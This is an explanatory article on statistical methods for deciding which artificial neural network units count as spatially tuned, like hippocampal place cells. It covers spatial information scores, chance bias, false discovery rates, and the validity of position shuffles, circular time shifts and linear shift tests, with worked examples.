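# Shuffle tests and false discoveries when screening neural network units for spatial tuning

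## Measuring spatial tuning and comparing it with chance

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation. Each one fires mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky discovered place cells in rats in the early 1970s. Hippocampal researchers record many neurons at once and need a rule for deciding which ones count as place cells, so over the decades they have developed a range of scores and significance tests. Researchers who study artificial neural networks have adopted these tools.

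Researchers ask whether a network that learns to navigate, or to predict or reconstruct what a moving agent senses, develops units that behave like place cells. An early report, *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses* (2016), described hidden units with stable place tuning in a recurrent network, one whose activity feeds back into itself from one time step to the next. Wang, Di Tullio and colleagues (2024), in *Time Makes Space*, found place-like units in a recurrent network of 1,000 hidden units that learned to fill in noisy and partly masked sensory input. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) reported units tuned to branches, end points and paths of a maze, but did not treat them as direct counterparts of neurons. In *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025),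 the hidden units of one navigating agent had tuning spread over the environment, unlike typical place cells. Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, found many units that meet place-cell criteria in networks trained only to recognise objects in photographs, and also in untrained networks with random weights.

Striking examples are therefore easy to find. Supporting a claim about how many units are tuned requires scoring every unit and estimating what those scores would be by chance.

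### From a trajectory to a rate map

An agent moves through an environment while the network processes the resulting inputs, and the researcher records the agent's position and each unit's activation at every time step. The researcher then divides the environment into small bins and, for each unit, averages the activation over all the time steps the agent spent in each bin. This grid of averages is the unit's rate map. The word "rate" comes from neuroscience, where the map holds spikes per second; for an artificial unit, it holds mean activation. Bins that the agent never visited have no average, and researchers usually leave them undefined rather than setting them to zero.

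Most studies freeze the network first so that the units do not change during mapping. Wang and colleagues paused learning and ran a 20-minute recording 20 times. *REMI* (2025), a model of path planning, used 200 batches of 512 five-second trajectories, which gave about 1,008 visits per location. By contrast, *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) keeps a running map during training and updates only the bins that the latest trajectories crossed, so neighbouring bins can date from different stages of learning.

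### The spatial information score

The most common score for a rate map is spatial information:

I = Σᵢ pᵢ (rᵢ / r) log₂(rᵢ / r)

Here i indexes the bins, pᵢ is the share of time the agent spent in bin i, rᵢ is the unit's average activity in that bin, and r = Σᵢ pᵢrᵢ is its average activity over the whole recording. A bin with zero activity contributes nothing to the sum.

If the agent visits four bins equally often, every pᵢ is 1/4. A unit with rates 8, 0, 0, 0 has a mean of 2. Only the active bin contributes to the score, and its ratio is 4, so the score is 1/4 × 4 × log₂4 = 2 bits. This is the highest possible score for four equally visited bins, because the agent is always in the same bin when the unit is active. A unit with rates 3, 2, 2, 1 also has a mean of 2, but its ratios are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. The two middle bins contribute nothing because log₂1 is zero, so the score is 1/4 × (1.5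 × 0.585 − 0.5 × 1), or about 0.09 bits.

The formula derives from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. *On Information Metrics for Spatial Coding* (Souza, Pavão and colleagues, 2018) gives the derivation. It assumes a time window Δt so short that a neuron fires at most once, so the probability of a spike is rᵢΔt in bin i and rΔt overall. Substituting these probabilities into the definition of mutual information and dropping the terms in Δt² leaves Δt Σᵢ pᵢrᵢ log₂(rᵢ / r). Dividing this by Δt gives bits per second, and dividing that by r gives bits per spike, the version above.

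An artificial unit fires no spikes, so the derivation does not strictly apply to it and "bits per spike" is not a literal description. *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent* uses bits per time step instead. Neuroscientists face the same difficulty with calcium imaging, which tracks a slow fluorescent signal rather than spikes, so *Postsynaptic burst reactivation of hippocampal neurons enables associative plasticity* reports its scores in arbitrary units. The formula still measures how unevenly a unit responds across locations. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by ten does not change the score, which is useful because activations have no natural scale. But the score depends only on the average response at each location. In simulations, Souza and colleagues found that it stayed roughly constant whether a cell responded to its place on many passes or few, as long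 as the mean map was the same.

Negative activity is a more serious problem for networks, because the logarithm of a negative ratio is undefined and r can be zero if positive and negative values cancel. Networks whose units apply ReLU (which sets negative values to zero) or softplus (a smooth version of ReLU that is always positive) avoid the problem. Many others, including the widely used LSTM, have units whose output ranges from −1 to 1. Before scoring such units, the researcher has to set negative values to zero or add a constant to the output.

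The choice of transformation changes the score. Suppose a unit has steady activations of 4, 1, −1 and −2 in four equal bins. Rectified to 4, 1, 0 and 0, it scores about 1.28 bits. With an offset of 2, the rates become 6, 3, 1 and 0 and the score falls to 0.70. With an offset of 10, it falls to 0.03. Neither offset changes how the unit's activation depends on position. Souza and colleagues likewise note that adding a constant to every bin lowers a neuron's spatial information but leaves position just as easy to decode from the cell. Rectification, by contrast, discards any information about position in the unit's negative range. A score for units of this kind is hard to interpret unless the paper states the transformation.

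### Why an untuned unit scores above zero

The unit with rates 3, 2, 2, 1 could be weakly tuned, or its true average could be 2 in every bin, with measured averages of 3 and 1 in two bins because the agent spent little time there. Each bin's average is noisy because it comes from a limited number of samples. The formula counts any unevenness as information, including unevenness caused by noise. The score can never be negative, so these errors raise the average score across units instead of cancelling out.

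For an untuned unit with independent samples, the size of this excess is easy to approximate while it remains small:

excess ≈ (N − 1) / (2 ln 2) × (σ / r)² / T

N is the number of bins, T is the number of samples, and σ is the standard deviation of the unit's activity across samples. When σ equals r and there are 2,000 samples, the excess is about 0.04 bits with 100 bins and about 0.14 bits with 400 bins. With 20,000 samples, the excess for 400 bins falls to 0.014 bits.

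Recordings from neurons show the same pattern. Sheintuch, Rubin and Ziv (2022), in *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity*, computed spatial information for hippocampal neurons in mice before and after shuffling the data to break the link between activity and position. The shuffled scores were still above zero. They fell with longer recordings and more active cells, and rose with smaller bins. One cell without significant tuning scored higher than a significantly tuned cell because it fired less. In simulated cells, whose true values were known, the ordinary calculation overestimated spatial information by an average of 0.26 bits per spike. Chance can account for nearly all of the score. Chockanathan and Padmanabhan (2024), in *Differential disruptions in population coding along the dorsal-ventral axis of CA1*, report a mean of 0.132 for neurons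 in one part of the hippocampus of healthy old mice, compared with 0.124 for shuffled versions of the same spike trains.

Shuffled data can help decide whether a score is higher than chance, but subtracting the average shuffled score is a poor way to estimate the true information. When Sheintuch and colleagues did this for their simulated cells, the estimate was 0.21 bits too low. The shuffled data have a larger bias than the original data because a tuned cell concentrates its activity in a few bins and shuffling scatters it over many more. Two more elaborate corrections, which use how the score changes with recording length, came within about 0.05 bits of the true value on average.

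A simulated agent can run for much longer than a mouse. With roughly 1,000 independent visits per bin, as many as in *REMI*, the approximation above gives an excess of less than a thousandth of a bit for a unit with σ equal to r. But many network units are sparse, and an untuned unit that is on in 1 per cent of time steps and off otherwise would still have an excess of about 0.07 bits. Successive samples along a trajectory also resemble each other, so the effective number of samples is smaller than the number of time steps.

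A fixed cutoff therefore does not mean the same thing in two studies. *Evaluating place cell detection methods in Rats and Humans* (Zhang, Donoghue and colleagues, 2026) lists rodent studies with cutoffs between 0.25 and 0.5 bits per spike. In the paper's own human recordings, 10.1 per cent of neurons exceed 0.25 and only 0.34 per cent exceed 0.5, so the choice of cutoff within this accepted range changes the share that passes about thirtyfold. For artificial units, Wang and colleagues use a cutoff of 5. Under the usual definition, the maximum score with equally visited bins is log₂ of the number of bins, so a score above 5 is impossible with 32 or fewer. But Wang and colleagues describe the weight pᵢ as a probability of the cell firing, whereas the usual definition uses the probability of the agent being in the bin, so their scores may not be on the same scale as those in the rodent studies.

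### Chance, false positives and false discoveries

The alternative to a fixed cutoff is to compare each unit with its own chance level. The null hypothesis is that the unit's activity is unrelated to the agent's position. The scores the unit would produce if that were true form its null distribution. Researchers cannot observe this distribution directly, so they estimate it by shuffling the data hundreds or thousands of times, for instance by shifting the activity in time relative to the positions, and recomputing the score after each shuffle. Much of what makes a fixed cutoff unreliable, including bin count, recording length and sparseness, affects the shuffled scores as well as the real one.

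The p-value is the probability of getting a score at least as high as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. If 12 of 1,000 shuffled scores reach the observed score, the p-value is about 0.012. This is not the probability that the unit is untuned, which also depends on how common tuned units are.

The false positive rate is the share of untuned units that pass the test, and researchers set it by choosing the threshold. *Effects of Novelty and Temporal Distance on Postexperience Spike Patterns* required a neuron's score to be in the top 1 per cent of scores from 1,000 time-shifted copies, for a nominal false positive rate of 1 per cent. *Collective behavior of place and non-place neurons in the hippocampal network* (2016) required only the 80th percentile of 500 shuffles, and 32 of 78 neurons qualified. At that threshold one in five untuned neurons passes, so about 16 of the 78 would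 be expected to qualify even if none were place cells.

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of untuned units among those that pass the test. It can differ greatly from the false positive rate. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, of which 100 are tuned. The test detects 80 per cent of the tuned units (its power) and has a false positive rate of 5 per cent.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
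| Tuned units | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Untuned units | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All units | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is 5 per cent (45 of 900), but 36 per cent of the units that pass (45 of 125) are untuned. If only 10 units in the layer were tuned, about 8 of them and about 50 untuned units would pass the same test, so about 86 per cent of the supposed place units would be false. In a real network, we can fill in only the totals in the bottom row of this table, because we don't know which units are tuned.

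### The steps of a screen

*INTENSE* (2026), a study of selectivity in calcium recordings, includes a conventional place-cell screen. It builds a smoothed rate map for each neuron, computes spatial information, repeats the calculation on 1,000 time-shifted copies, and accepts a neuron whose score is more than three standard deviations above the shuffled mean. Of 30,105 neuron-sessions (one neuron in one recording session), 8,246 passed. A full screen of a network layer has six steps:

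1. Score every unit from its rate map, after fixing the bins, the smoothing and the treatment of negative activations.
2. Shuffle the data many times in a way that breaks the link with position but preserves the other properties of the activity, and score each shuffled copy exactly as the real data.
3. Set a threshold from the shuffled scores, or turn each unit's score into a p-value.
4. Correct for the number of units, for example with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sets the p-value cutoff so as to limit the FDR.
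5. Check the whole procedure on data known to contain no tuning, and count how many units pass.
6. Report the number of units tested and the number that passed, together with the score, the type and number of shuffles, the threshold, the correction and any units left out beforehand.

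## Making the shuffled data: circular time shifts and position shuffles

A rate map depends only on which activation is paired with which position, so researchers produce shuffled data by keeping the recorded activations and positions and changing the pairing. A position shuffle reassigns the positions of individual time steps, while a circular time shift shifts the whole activity trace along the trajectory. The two methods can give very different chance levels for the same unit, because a position shuffle also scrambles the order of events in time.

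### The position shuffle

Take a recording of T time steps, with an activation and a position at each step.

1. Put the numbers from 1 to T in a random order.
2. Rearrange the positions in that order, so that each activation gets the position from a randomly chosen step. Both coordinates of a position move together. Otherwise the shuffled agent could appear in places that the real one never visited.
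3. Recompute the rate map and the score in the same way as for the real data.
4. Repeat with a new random order, typically 1,000 times.

A position shuffle uses every activation and every position exactly once, so it does not change the mean, spread or sparseness of the unit's activity, or the time spent in each bin. It breaks the link between activity and position, as intended, but it also removes the effect of autocorrelation. An agent usually stays in a bin for several steps, and a slowly varying unit's activation barely changes in that time. After the shuffle, the activations in that bin come from all over the recording.

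Researchers who record neurons sometimes randomise the spike times instead. *3D Hippocampal Place Field Dynamics in Free-Flying Echolocating Bats* did this 1,000 times for each neuron, keeping its number of spikes the same. A place field counted as significant if fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffled fields overlapped with at least 75 per cent of it, and 217 of 341 neurons qualified. The paper added a second analysis that shuffled the positions, because randomising spike times can abolish a neuron's bursts, which are rapid runs of spikes. Since a burst puts several spikes in one place, chance produces more concentrated maps in a bursting neuron than in one with scattered spikes.

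### The circular time shift

1. Choose a shift s at random, between a minimum of m steps and a maximum of T − m steps.
2. Pair the position at step t with the activation at step t + s. Where t + s runs past the end of the recording, carry on from the beginning of the activity trace.
3. Recompute the rate map and the score exactly as for the real data.
4. Repeat with a new value of s.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Multiplexed representation of others in the hippocampal CA1 subfield of female mice* to test neurons in mice that shared an arena with another mouse. They shifted each neuron's calcium trace in time, wrapping the end round to the start of the session, and computed spatial information for 1,000 such copies. They classed a neuron as a place cell if its real spatial information exceeded the 95th percentile of its shuffled scores and its maps from the two halves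 of the session were similar. By these criteria, 42.7 per cent of the neurons were place cells.

A circular shift keeps everything that a position shuffle keeps, as well as the order of the activations and the agent's path, so it preserves the autocorrelation of both. It destroys the alignment between the activity and the path. For example, when Trimper, Trettel and colleagues (2017) shifted neurons' spikes in time in *Methodological Caveats in the Detection of Coordinated Replay*, the intervals between spikes stayed fixed and only the places where the spikes fell changed.

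Shifting the behaviour is equivalent to shifting the neural signal, and *INTENSE* shifts the behaviour. The shifted data contain one artificial join, where the end of the series meets its beginning. The join has little effect if the series is similar at both ends, but circular shifts can fail when signals drift over the recording.

### A worked example with twelve time steps

An agent visits four bins in the order A, B, C, D and spends three time steps in each. A unit is active only during the three steps in B, so it scores the maximum of 2 bits.

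A position shuffle can place the three active steps anywhere among the twelve, which gives 220 arrangements. A circular shift keeps those steps together, so it gives only 12 arrangements, counting the original. The score depends on how many bins the activity falls in.

| Activity falls in | Score (bits) | Position shuffle | Circular shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bin | 2.00 | 4 | 4 |
| Two bins | 1.08 | 108 | 8 |
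| Three bins | 0.42 | 108 | 0 |
| Total | | 220 | 12 |

Under the position shuffle, 4 of 220 arrangements score as high as the real data, so p is about 0.018, while under the circular shift 4 of 12 do, so p is about 0.33. With a cutoff at the 95th percentile, the unit passes the position shuffle, where the threshold is 1.08 bits. The threshold for the circular shift is 2 bits, which the unit equals but cannot exceed.

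The second answer is right if the unit varies slowly. Suppose it switches on once, at a random moment unrelated to position, and stays on for three steps. The agent enters a new bin at four of the twelve possible starting moments, so a third of such units would score 2 bits. The position shuffle treats the three active steps as three separate coincidences, when the second and third followed automatically from the first.

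Only further visits can add evidence. Suppose the agent makes a second pass through the same bins in the order A, C, D, B, and the unit is again active only in B. Of the 24 alignments, only the original now scores 2 bits, so p falls to about 0.042. The position shuffle gives a p of about 0.00003 because it treats all six active steps as independent.

If the agent repeats its first pass through A, B, C, D with the same timing, 8 of the 24 shifts score 2 bits and p stays at 0.33. A unit with its own 12-step rhythm and no position information could produce the same recording. The test is therefore more informative when the simulated agent follows an irregular path than when it runs identical laps.

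### How autocorrelation raises chance scores

Slow variation makes unrelated signals look related in many kinds of data. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, the neuroscientist Guido Meijer reported in 2021, as satire, that 70 per cent of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. Two series that both change slowly will often rise and fall together for a while, and this correlation will appear highly significant if the test treats every time point as independent.

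In the earlier example, with 400 bins and 20,000 independent samples, an untuned unit scored about 0.014 bits of spatial information. If the agent instead takes ten steps to cross each bin, and the unit's activation stays constant during each crossing and then changes to an unrelated value, the recording contains only about 2,000 independent samples and the unit scores about 0.14 bits. Its position-shuffled copies still score about 0.014 bits because shuffling breaks up the runs of ten, so the untuned unit scores ten times its apparent chance level. Circularly shifted copies keep the runs, so their scores rise along with the real unit's score.

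*INTENSE* tested the effect of autocorrelation on synthetic data in which the true relationships were known. Each data set contained 500 signals and 20 behavioural variables over 40 minutes. Every signal depended on exactly one variable, so 500 of the 10,000 signal-variable pairs (5 per cent) were truly related. The signals imitated calcium imaging recordings of neurons. Each had occasional events, which became 2 to 64 times more frequent when its variable was in the preferred range. Each event produced a pulse of fluorescence that faded with a time constant of 2 seconds. The benchmark also varied how often a neuron failed to respond.

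The standard statistical tests, which treat successive samples as independent, found most of the true pairs, but on average only 6 to 13 per cent of their detections were correct. Picking pairs at random would give 5 per cent. For example, a test that finds 400 true pairs and is right in 10 per cent of its detections also accepts 3,600 of the 9,500 false pairs. All the tests used a p-value threshold of 0.001, which should let through about 10 false pairs.

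In simulations with strong signals and reliable responses, a two-stage test used circular shifts to detect neuron-variable pairs. The first stage used only 100 shifts and kept any pair that scored higher on the real data than on every shifted version. At this stage, 58 per cent of the pairs kept were true when the variable was continuous, such as speed, and 61 per cent when it was discrete, such as whether the animal is touching an object. The second stage used thousands of shifts and a stricter threshold, which raised these figures to 99 and 92 per cent. When the simulated neurons skipped more of their responses, the test missed more true pairs for continuous variables, but 98 to 99 per cent of its detections were still correct.

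Tests that assumed independence did not become reliable with stronger signals, and for discrete variables their detections became less accurate as the signal grew. *INTENSE* attributes this to frequent events whose slow pulses merge into long plateaus, which falsely register in these tests as a dependence on behaviour. The shifted copies contain the same plateaus, so the chance level rises too.

The benchmark did not include a position shuffle, but that method also assumes that samples are independent, so it should fail in the same way. The exact percentages apply to synthetic neurons and a general measure of mutual information, and an artificial unit may vary faster or slower than a calcium signal. A recurrent unit that holds its state for many steps has the same problem, but the problem is much smaller for a unit that changes at every step.

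*A non-spatial account of place and grid cells based on clustering models* recognised that its artificial units' activations were correlated in time because they followed a moving agent, but its shuffle may not have solved the problem. The study shuffled the activations in time, moving each one at least 20 trials from its original position. If each activation moved on its own, as the description suggests, this separates activity from location but does not preserve autocorrelation. The study's cautious threshold, the highest of the 200 cutoffs from its simulation runs, would partly offset the problem.

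### When a position shuffle is sound

A position shuffle is valid if every ordering of the samples was equally likely. This is the case when a feed-forward network, which has no memory of earlier inputs, receives images from locations drawn independently at random, so there is no autocorrelation to preserve. The position shuffle also has a practical advantage here, because T samples have only T circular shifts but T! orderings.

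A position shuffle requires only one of the two series, positions or activations, to consist of independent samples. A recurrent network can therefore have strongly autocorrelated activity and still allow a position shuffle, provided that each position is drawn independently of the earlier ones. A feed-forward network has no memory, but that alone does not justify the shuffle. If it receives successive frames along a continuous path, neighbouring frames look alike and its activations change slowly. A researcher who controls the simulation can often sample random locations, but a network that tracks its position by adding up its own movements needs a continuous path to work.

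Many studies of feed-forward networks sample several views from each location, for instance by turning a camera through eight directions. These views show much of the same scenery, so a unit tends to respond to them similarly. Because they are not independent samples, the shuffle must reassign all the views from a location together.

In a dataset of 100 locations with eight views each, grouped into 25 bins of four locations, half the variance in a unit's activations might come from differences between locations, with neighbouring locations no more alike than distant ones. Eight views from one location would then carry about as much information about the unit's average activation as two independent samples. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the unit scores about 0.10 bits by chance, while shuffling all 800 images separately gives an average of 0.02 bits. Nearly every such unit would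 pass the test, although none has a place field larger than a single location.

Moving all the views from a location together works only if each bin contains several locations. With one location per bin and the same number of views in each, the shuffle only changes the order of the bins. Spatial information does not depend on that order, so every shuffled copy gets the same score as the real data, and the test cannot distinguish tuned units from untuned ones.

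The same reasoning applies to networks that researchers run on many short trajectories, such as the five-second ones in *REMI*. Samples within a trajectory depend on each other, but separate trajectories are independent if the network starts afresh for each one. A researcher can then swap activity between whole trajectories of equal length. This preserves the order of activity within each trajectory, including any dependence on the time since the start.

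### The minimum shift

Very small circular shifts barely change the data. If a mouse moves at 10 centimetres a second, a half-second shift displaces a unit's activity by only 5 centimetres, and a place field 30 centimetres wide stays almost intact. The shifted copy's score then reflects the unit's tuning rather than its chance level. Including such copies raises the threshold and makes the test miss tuned units, so the minimum shift m excludes them. The test should also exclude shifts close to the full length of the recording, because wrapping brings the activity back to nearly its original alignment.

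The minimum shift varies between studies. *Large-scale two-photon calcium imaging in freely moving mice* kept shifts at least 30 seconds from either end of the session. *Intrinsic Bipolar Head‐Direction Cells in the Medial Entorhinal Cortex* used a minimum of 20 seconds, and *Irregular distribution of grid cell firing fields in rats* required shifts of more than 20 seconds. *INTENSE* excluded shifts within 10 seconds of the delay that best matched activity to behaviour. Ten seconds is five times the assumed decay time of its calcium signal. In a simulation, *DC-shifts in amplitude in-field generated by an oscillatory interference model* used shifts of 5 to 95 per cent of the data points.

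If the minimum shift is 5% of the recording, it is 30 seconds in a 10-minute recording but 3 minutes in an hour-long one. The time it takes for a unit's activity and an agent's position to become unrelated to their earlier values does not depend on the recording's length, so a minimum based on that time is easier to justify. A minimum in seconds cannot be applied directly to a network, because its time steps may not correspond to any fixed duration. One practical method is to plot the average score against the size of the shift and set the minimum where the curve levels off.

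In short recordings, excluding short shifts can also cause too many untuned units to pass the test. Suppose an untuned unit's activity happens to line up well with the trajectory, and its score stays high for shifts of up to 3 seconds in either direction. Those 6 seconds make up 1 per cent of all possible shifts in a 10-minute recording. If the researcher excludes them, the real score looks rarer than it is. In a long simulated run, the same 6 seconds are a much smaller share of the possible shifts, so excluding them has little effect.

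### Shuffles that move firing fields or rate maps

Position shuffles and circular time shifts both simulate a unit whose activity is unrelated to position. If a researcher already accepts that a unit is spatially tuned and wants to test a more specific claim, such as that its fields form a regular pattern, the shuffled data should keep the tuning and destroy only the pattern.

The standard case is grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, whose many firing fields form a triangular lattice. A grid score measures how regular the lattice is. Researchers commonly compare this score with scores from time-shifted data, but *Framing of grid cells within and beyond navigation boundaries* argues that the comparison can only establish spatial tuning. Time-shifted maps are mostly smeared, whereas a neuron with a few compact but irregular fields may get a high grid score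 by chance. The study instead resampled each neuron's spike train while keeping some of the spatial structure. Its full selection procedure accepted 758 of 3,780 rate maps, with an average grid score of 1.26.

A field shuffle tests the arrangement of firing fields more directly. It moves each field in the rate map to a random location, without letting fields overlap. The number, size and strength of the fields stay the same, and only their relative positions change. Random arrangements of compact fields sometimes come close to a lattice, which the smeared maps from time shifts seldom do, so a field shuffle can set a stricter cutoff for the same unit and grid score.

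Another option is to shift the whole rate map. On a linear track, the researcher slides the map along by a random number of bins and wraps the end round to the start. Unlike a circular time shift, this operates in space and leaves the field intact. If the agent visits all the bins equally often, the shift cannot change spatial information. For example, a map with rates 8, 0, 0, 0 becomes 0, 8, 0, 0 and still scores 2 bits. Shifting the map therefore cannot show whether a single unit is tuned, but it can test whether the fields of different units are related in a particular way.

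Neuroscientists use it in this way to study replay, in which place cells fire during rest in an order that retraces an earlier path. *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay* left the spikes unchanged and rotated each neuron's place field by a different random amount. This preserved the shape of each field, but the sequence of neurons no longer corresponded to a path. The study also used two other nulls. One permuted the time bins within each replay event, which kept the neurons' joint activity at each moment but destroyed the order of those moments. The other permuted the neurons' identities, which kept the order but assigned the activity to the wrong place fields.

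Trimper and colleagues compared two tests for replay. One only rotated the rate maps. The stricter one also required a replay event to exceed a null made by shifting each neuron's spikes within the event. They also looked for coordination between place cells in some rats and grid cells in other rats, where none could exist. Some methods still detected it in a significant proportion of cases. Using stricter replay tests and requiring a minimum number of spikes greatly reduced these false detections.

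The choice of null also matters when position is correlated with another variable. Carpenter, Blackstad and colleagues studied whether place cells in rats are also tuned to egocentric bearing, the direction of a point in the room relative to the animal's heading. Many appeared to be under established procedures. But an animal tends to face particular directions in particular places, so a cell that responds only to place will also seem to respond to bearing. When the shuffled data preserved this correlation, very few bearing-tuned cells remained.

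Zhang, Cao and colleagues had a similar problem with neurons that seemed to represent the other mouse's position relative to the recorded mouse. When a mouse is near a wall, the other mouse can only be on the side away from the wall, so a place cell with a field near the border can pass a time-shift test for relative position. They concluded that some of these neurons were probably false positives. The time-shift test correctly identified these neurons as related to the behaviour, but it could not show whether they followed the mouse's own position or the relative position, because the shift broke the link with both at once.

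## Checking that a circular time shift is valid for the data

A circular time shift is a fair comparison only if the real alignment of activity and positions was no more likely than any shifted one. This requires the two series to be independent. One of them must also be cyclo-stationary, which Harris defines in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* as every sequence of values being exactly as probable as the same sequence rotated by any number of steps. The real data are then one draw from T equally probable rotations, so an untuned unit has at most a 5 per cent chance of scoring in the top 5 per cent.

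A cyclo-stationary series is stationary, meaning that its statistics do not change over the course of the recording. The step from its last sample back to its first must also be statistically like any other step between consecutive samples.

Stationarity describes the full set of recordings that a set-up could produce. A unit whose activation wanders slowly is stationary if it is as likely to rise as to fall at every stage, even though a single recording may show a clear trend. A unit that always starts low and ends high is not stationary. A single recording cannot distinguish these cases, but a researcher can run a network hundreds of times on fresh trajectories and average the unit's activation at each time step across the runs. If that average slopes, the unit is not stationary. A flat average supports stationarity but does not prove it, because the spread or speed of the fluctuations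 could still change over time. The same check works for the agent's position, and only one of the two series has to be stationary.

### A drifting unit and an agent that crosses the arena

Suppose an agent moves from west to east across an arena in 1,000 time steps, spending 250 steps in each of four bins. Over the same period, a unit's activation rises steadily from 0 to 1, and would do so regardless of where the agent is. The bin averages are about 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, which gives a score of 0.25 bits.

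A circular shift of 125 steps lowers the score to 0.09 bits. Only shifts of 250, 500 and 750 steps match the real score of 0.25 bits, because they move whole blocks of activity from one bin to another. Counting the original, four of the 1,000 alignments reach that score, so p is 0.004 and the untuned unit passes even at the 99th percentile.

The artificial join causes this result. Wrapping puts the unit's highest activations next to its lowest, and the bin where they meet gets an intermediate average. The real recording has no such jump, so it scores higher than the shifted copies for a reason unrelated to position.

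Neural recordings drift for many reasons. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* gives the example of a task in which a stimulus is more likely on the left for about 100 trials and then more likely on the right. If the electrode moves and loses a neuron after the first 100 trials, the neuron will appear to prefer the left. Units in an artificial network can also drift if training continues during the recording, or if a recurrent network takes a long time to settle from its initial state.

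### Episodes that start at the same place

Researchers often run simulated agents in short episodes and join them into one long series. Suppose there are 50 episodes of 200 steps, and the agent always starts in the same corner, leaves it after ten steps and takes a different route each time. A unit that responds to time since the start is active only during the first ten steps of each episode. All its activity falls in the starting corner, so its rate map has a single sharp place field.

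Activity and position both depend on the restart, and a circular shift breaks that shared timing. It moves the activity to a later stage of the episodes, when the agent could be anywhere, and the field disappears. Only shifts by a whole number of episodes preserve the field. These make up 50 of the 10,000 alignments, so p is 0.005.

Starting each episode at a random location prevents the problem. If the data already exist, the researcher can swap activity between whole episodes, as described earlier for short trajectories. The time-tracking unit is still active in the first ten steps of every episode after the swap, so its shuffled scores equal the real one and it fails the test. A place unit for that corner also responds when the agent returns there later in an episode. The swap separates those later responses from the visits to the corner and lowers the shuffled scores, so the place unit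 can still pass.

### Simulations that disagree about circular shifts

Harris used simulated data to test ten ways of handling slow signals. Each simulated session had 10 neurons and 200 trials. Each neuron's firing rate changed level at random times, about twice per session on average, and slowly varying noise was added. The behavioural variable was either a block variable, which switched between 0 and 1 every 50 to 70 trials, or a continuous variable generated in the same way as the firing rates. A linear regression predicted behaviour from all 10 neurons together. In half of the scenarios, the neurons had no relation to behaviour, so any detection in those scenarios was a false positive.

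In each scenario where the two series were unrelated, the ordinary significance test for regression found a relation in all 1,000 simulations. Cross-validation, which fits a model on some trials and tests it on others, also often found false relations, because a slow trend continues from the fitted trials into the held-out ones. The linear shift, which slides one series along the other without wrapping, kept the false positive rate close to or below the intended 5 per cent.

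| Method | False positives, block variable | False positives, continuous variable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression test | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation on random trials | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation on runs of consecutive trials | 54% | 92% |
| Cross-validation, predicting later trials from earlier ones | 1% | 61% |
| Linear shift, approximate version | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Linear shift, conservative version | 2.7% | 2.9% |

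Harris lists circular shifting, cross-validation, phase randomisation and detrending together as methods with false positive rates of up to 100 per cent. For circular shifting alone, he gives a histogram of p-values but no percentage, and describes the inflation as much greater than for linear shifting. Phase randomisation fails for a related reason. Its artificial signals have the same mix of frequencies as the original, but their ends always match and they contain more rapid fluctuation. They therefore predict behaviour worse, which makes the real data look better than they should.

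These rates do not carry over directly to a place-unit screen, which scores one unit at a time. But a rate map fits a separate average in every bin, so it is also flexible enough to fit a slow trend. The cross-validation results also matter for screens that require similar maps in both halves of a recording, because that requirement alone does not rule out drift.

*Insights in neuronal tuning*, a preprint published with its reviews by the journal eLife, reached a more favourable conclusion about circular shifts. It simulated cells driven by an unobserved variable and tested whether other variables, including a two-dimensional position, would wrongly appear to affect them. The circular shift test's false positive rate stayed near the intended 5 per cent. When position did affect the simulated cells, the test detected this more often than the other significance tests compared.

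One reviewer objected that readers might wrongly assume the circular shift is always safe. The study had modified the method to reduce the effect of the join, but it neither proved that the modification works nor analysed when it fails. The reviewer asked for simulations that compare the modified and plain versions as conditions change gradually from ones where the test works to ones where it fails. The study recommends the linear shift if the activity or the behaviour may have a trend.

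The two sets of results are compatible because joining the end of the series to its start mattered more in Harris's study than in *Insights in neuronal tuning*. In Harris's sessions, a neuron changed level only a few times, so its first and last values often differed and the join was one of the largest changes in the shifted series. The signals in *Insights in neuronal tuning* had a memory of about 20 time points in a series of 12,000, or about 600 separate stretches, so one extra jump hardly changed the score. The study also left out 75 points on each side of the join. Ordinary stationarity does not distinguish the two studies, since the simulated neurons in both were as likely to rise as to fall.

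A circular shift is therefore reasonable when the recording lasts hundreds of times longer than the time over which either the activity or the path stays correlated with itself. Only one of the two has to meet this condition, so the test is still reasonable for a slowly drifting unit if the agent crosses the arena hundreds of times on an irregular path. The agent in the example above crossed the arena only once, so its path did not meet the condition.

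### The linear shift

*A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (Harris, 2020) describes a test that avoids the join by discarding data at the ends. For a recording of T steps, it works as follows.

1. Choose a maximum shift N and set aside the first and last N positions. This leaves a central segment of T − 2N positions.
2. Pair this segment with the activations from the same time steps and compute the score.
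3. Slide the window of activations by every whole number of steps from −N to N, without wrapping, and compute the score each time. The positions stay the same throughout.
4. Count how many of the 2N + 1 scores are at least as high as the unshifted score, including the unshifted score itself. Call this count m.
5. Reject the null hypothesis at significance level α if m is no greater than α(N + 1).

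With N = 19 and α = 0.05, the unshifted score must be the highest of all 39. Nearby shifts have related scores, which can make a high rank more common than it would be if all ranks were equally likely. Suppose N is 4 and the score peaks at every fifth shift. Each peak is then the highest of the nine scores within four steps of it, so the unshifted score ranks first one time in five rather than one time in nine. This is why the limit in step 5 is not α(2N + 1), which would allow m = 1 at a p-value of 1/39.

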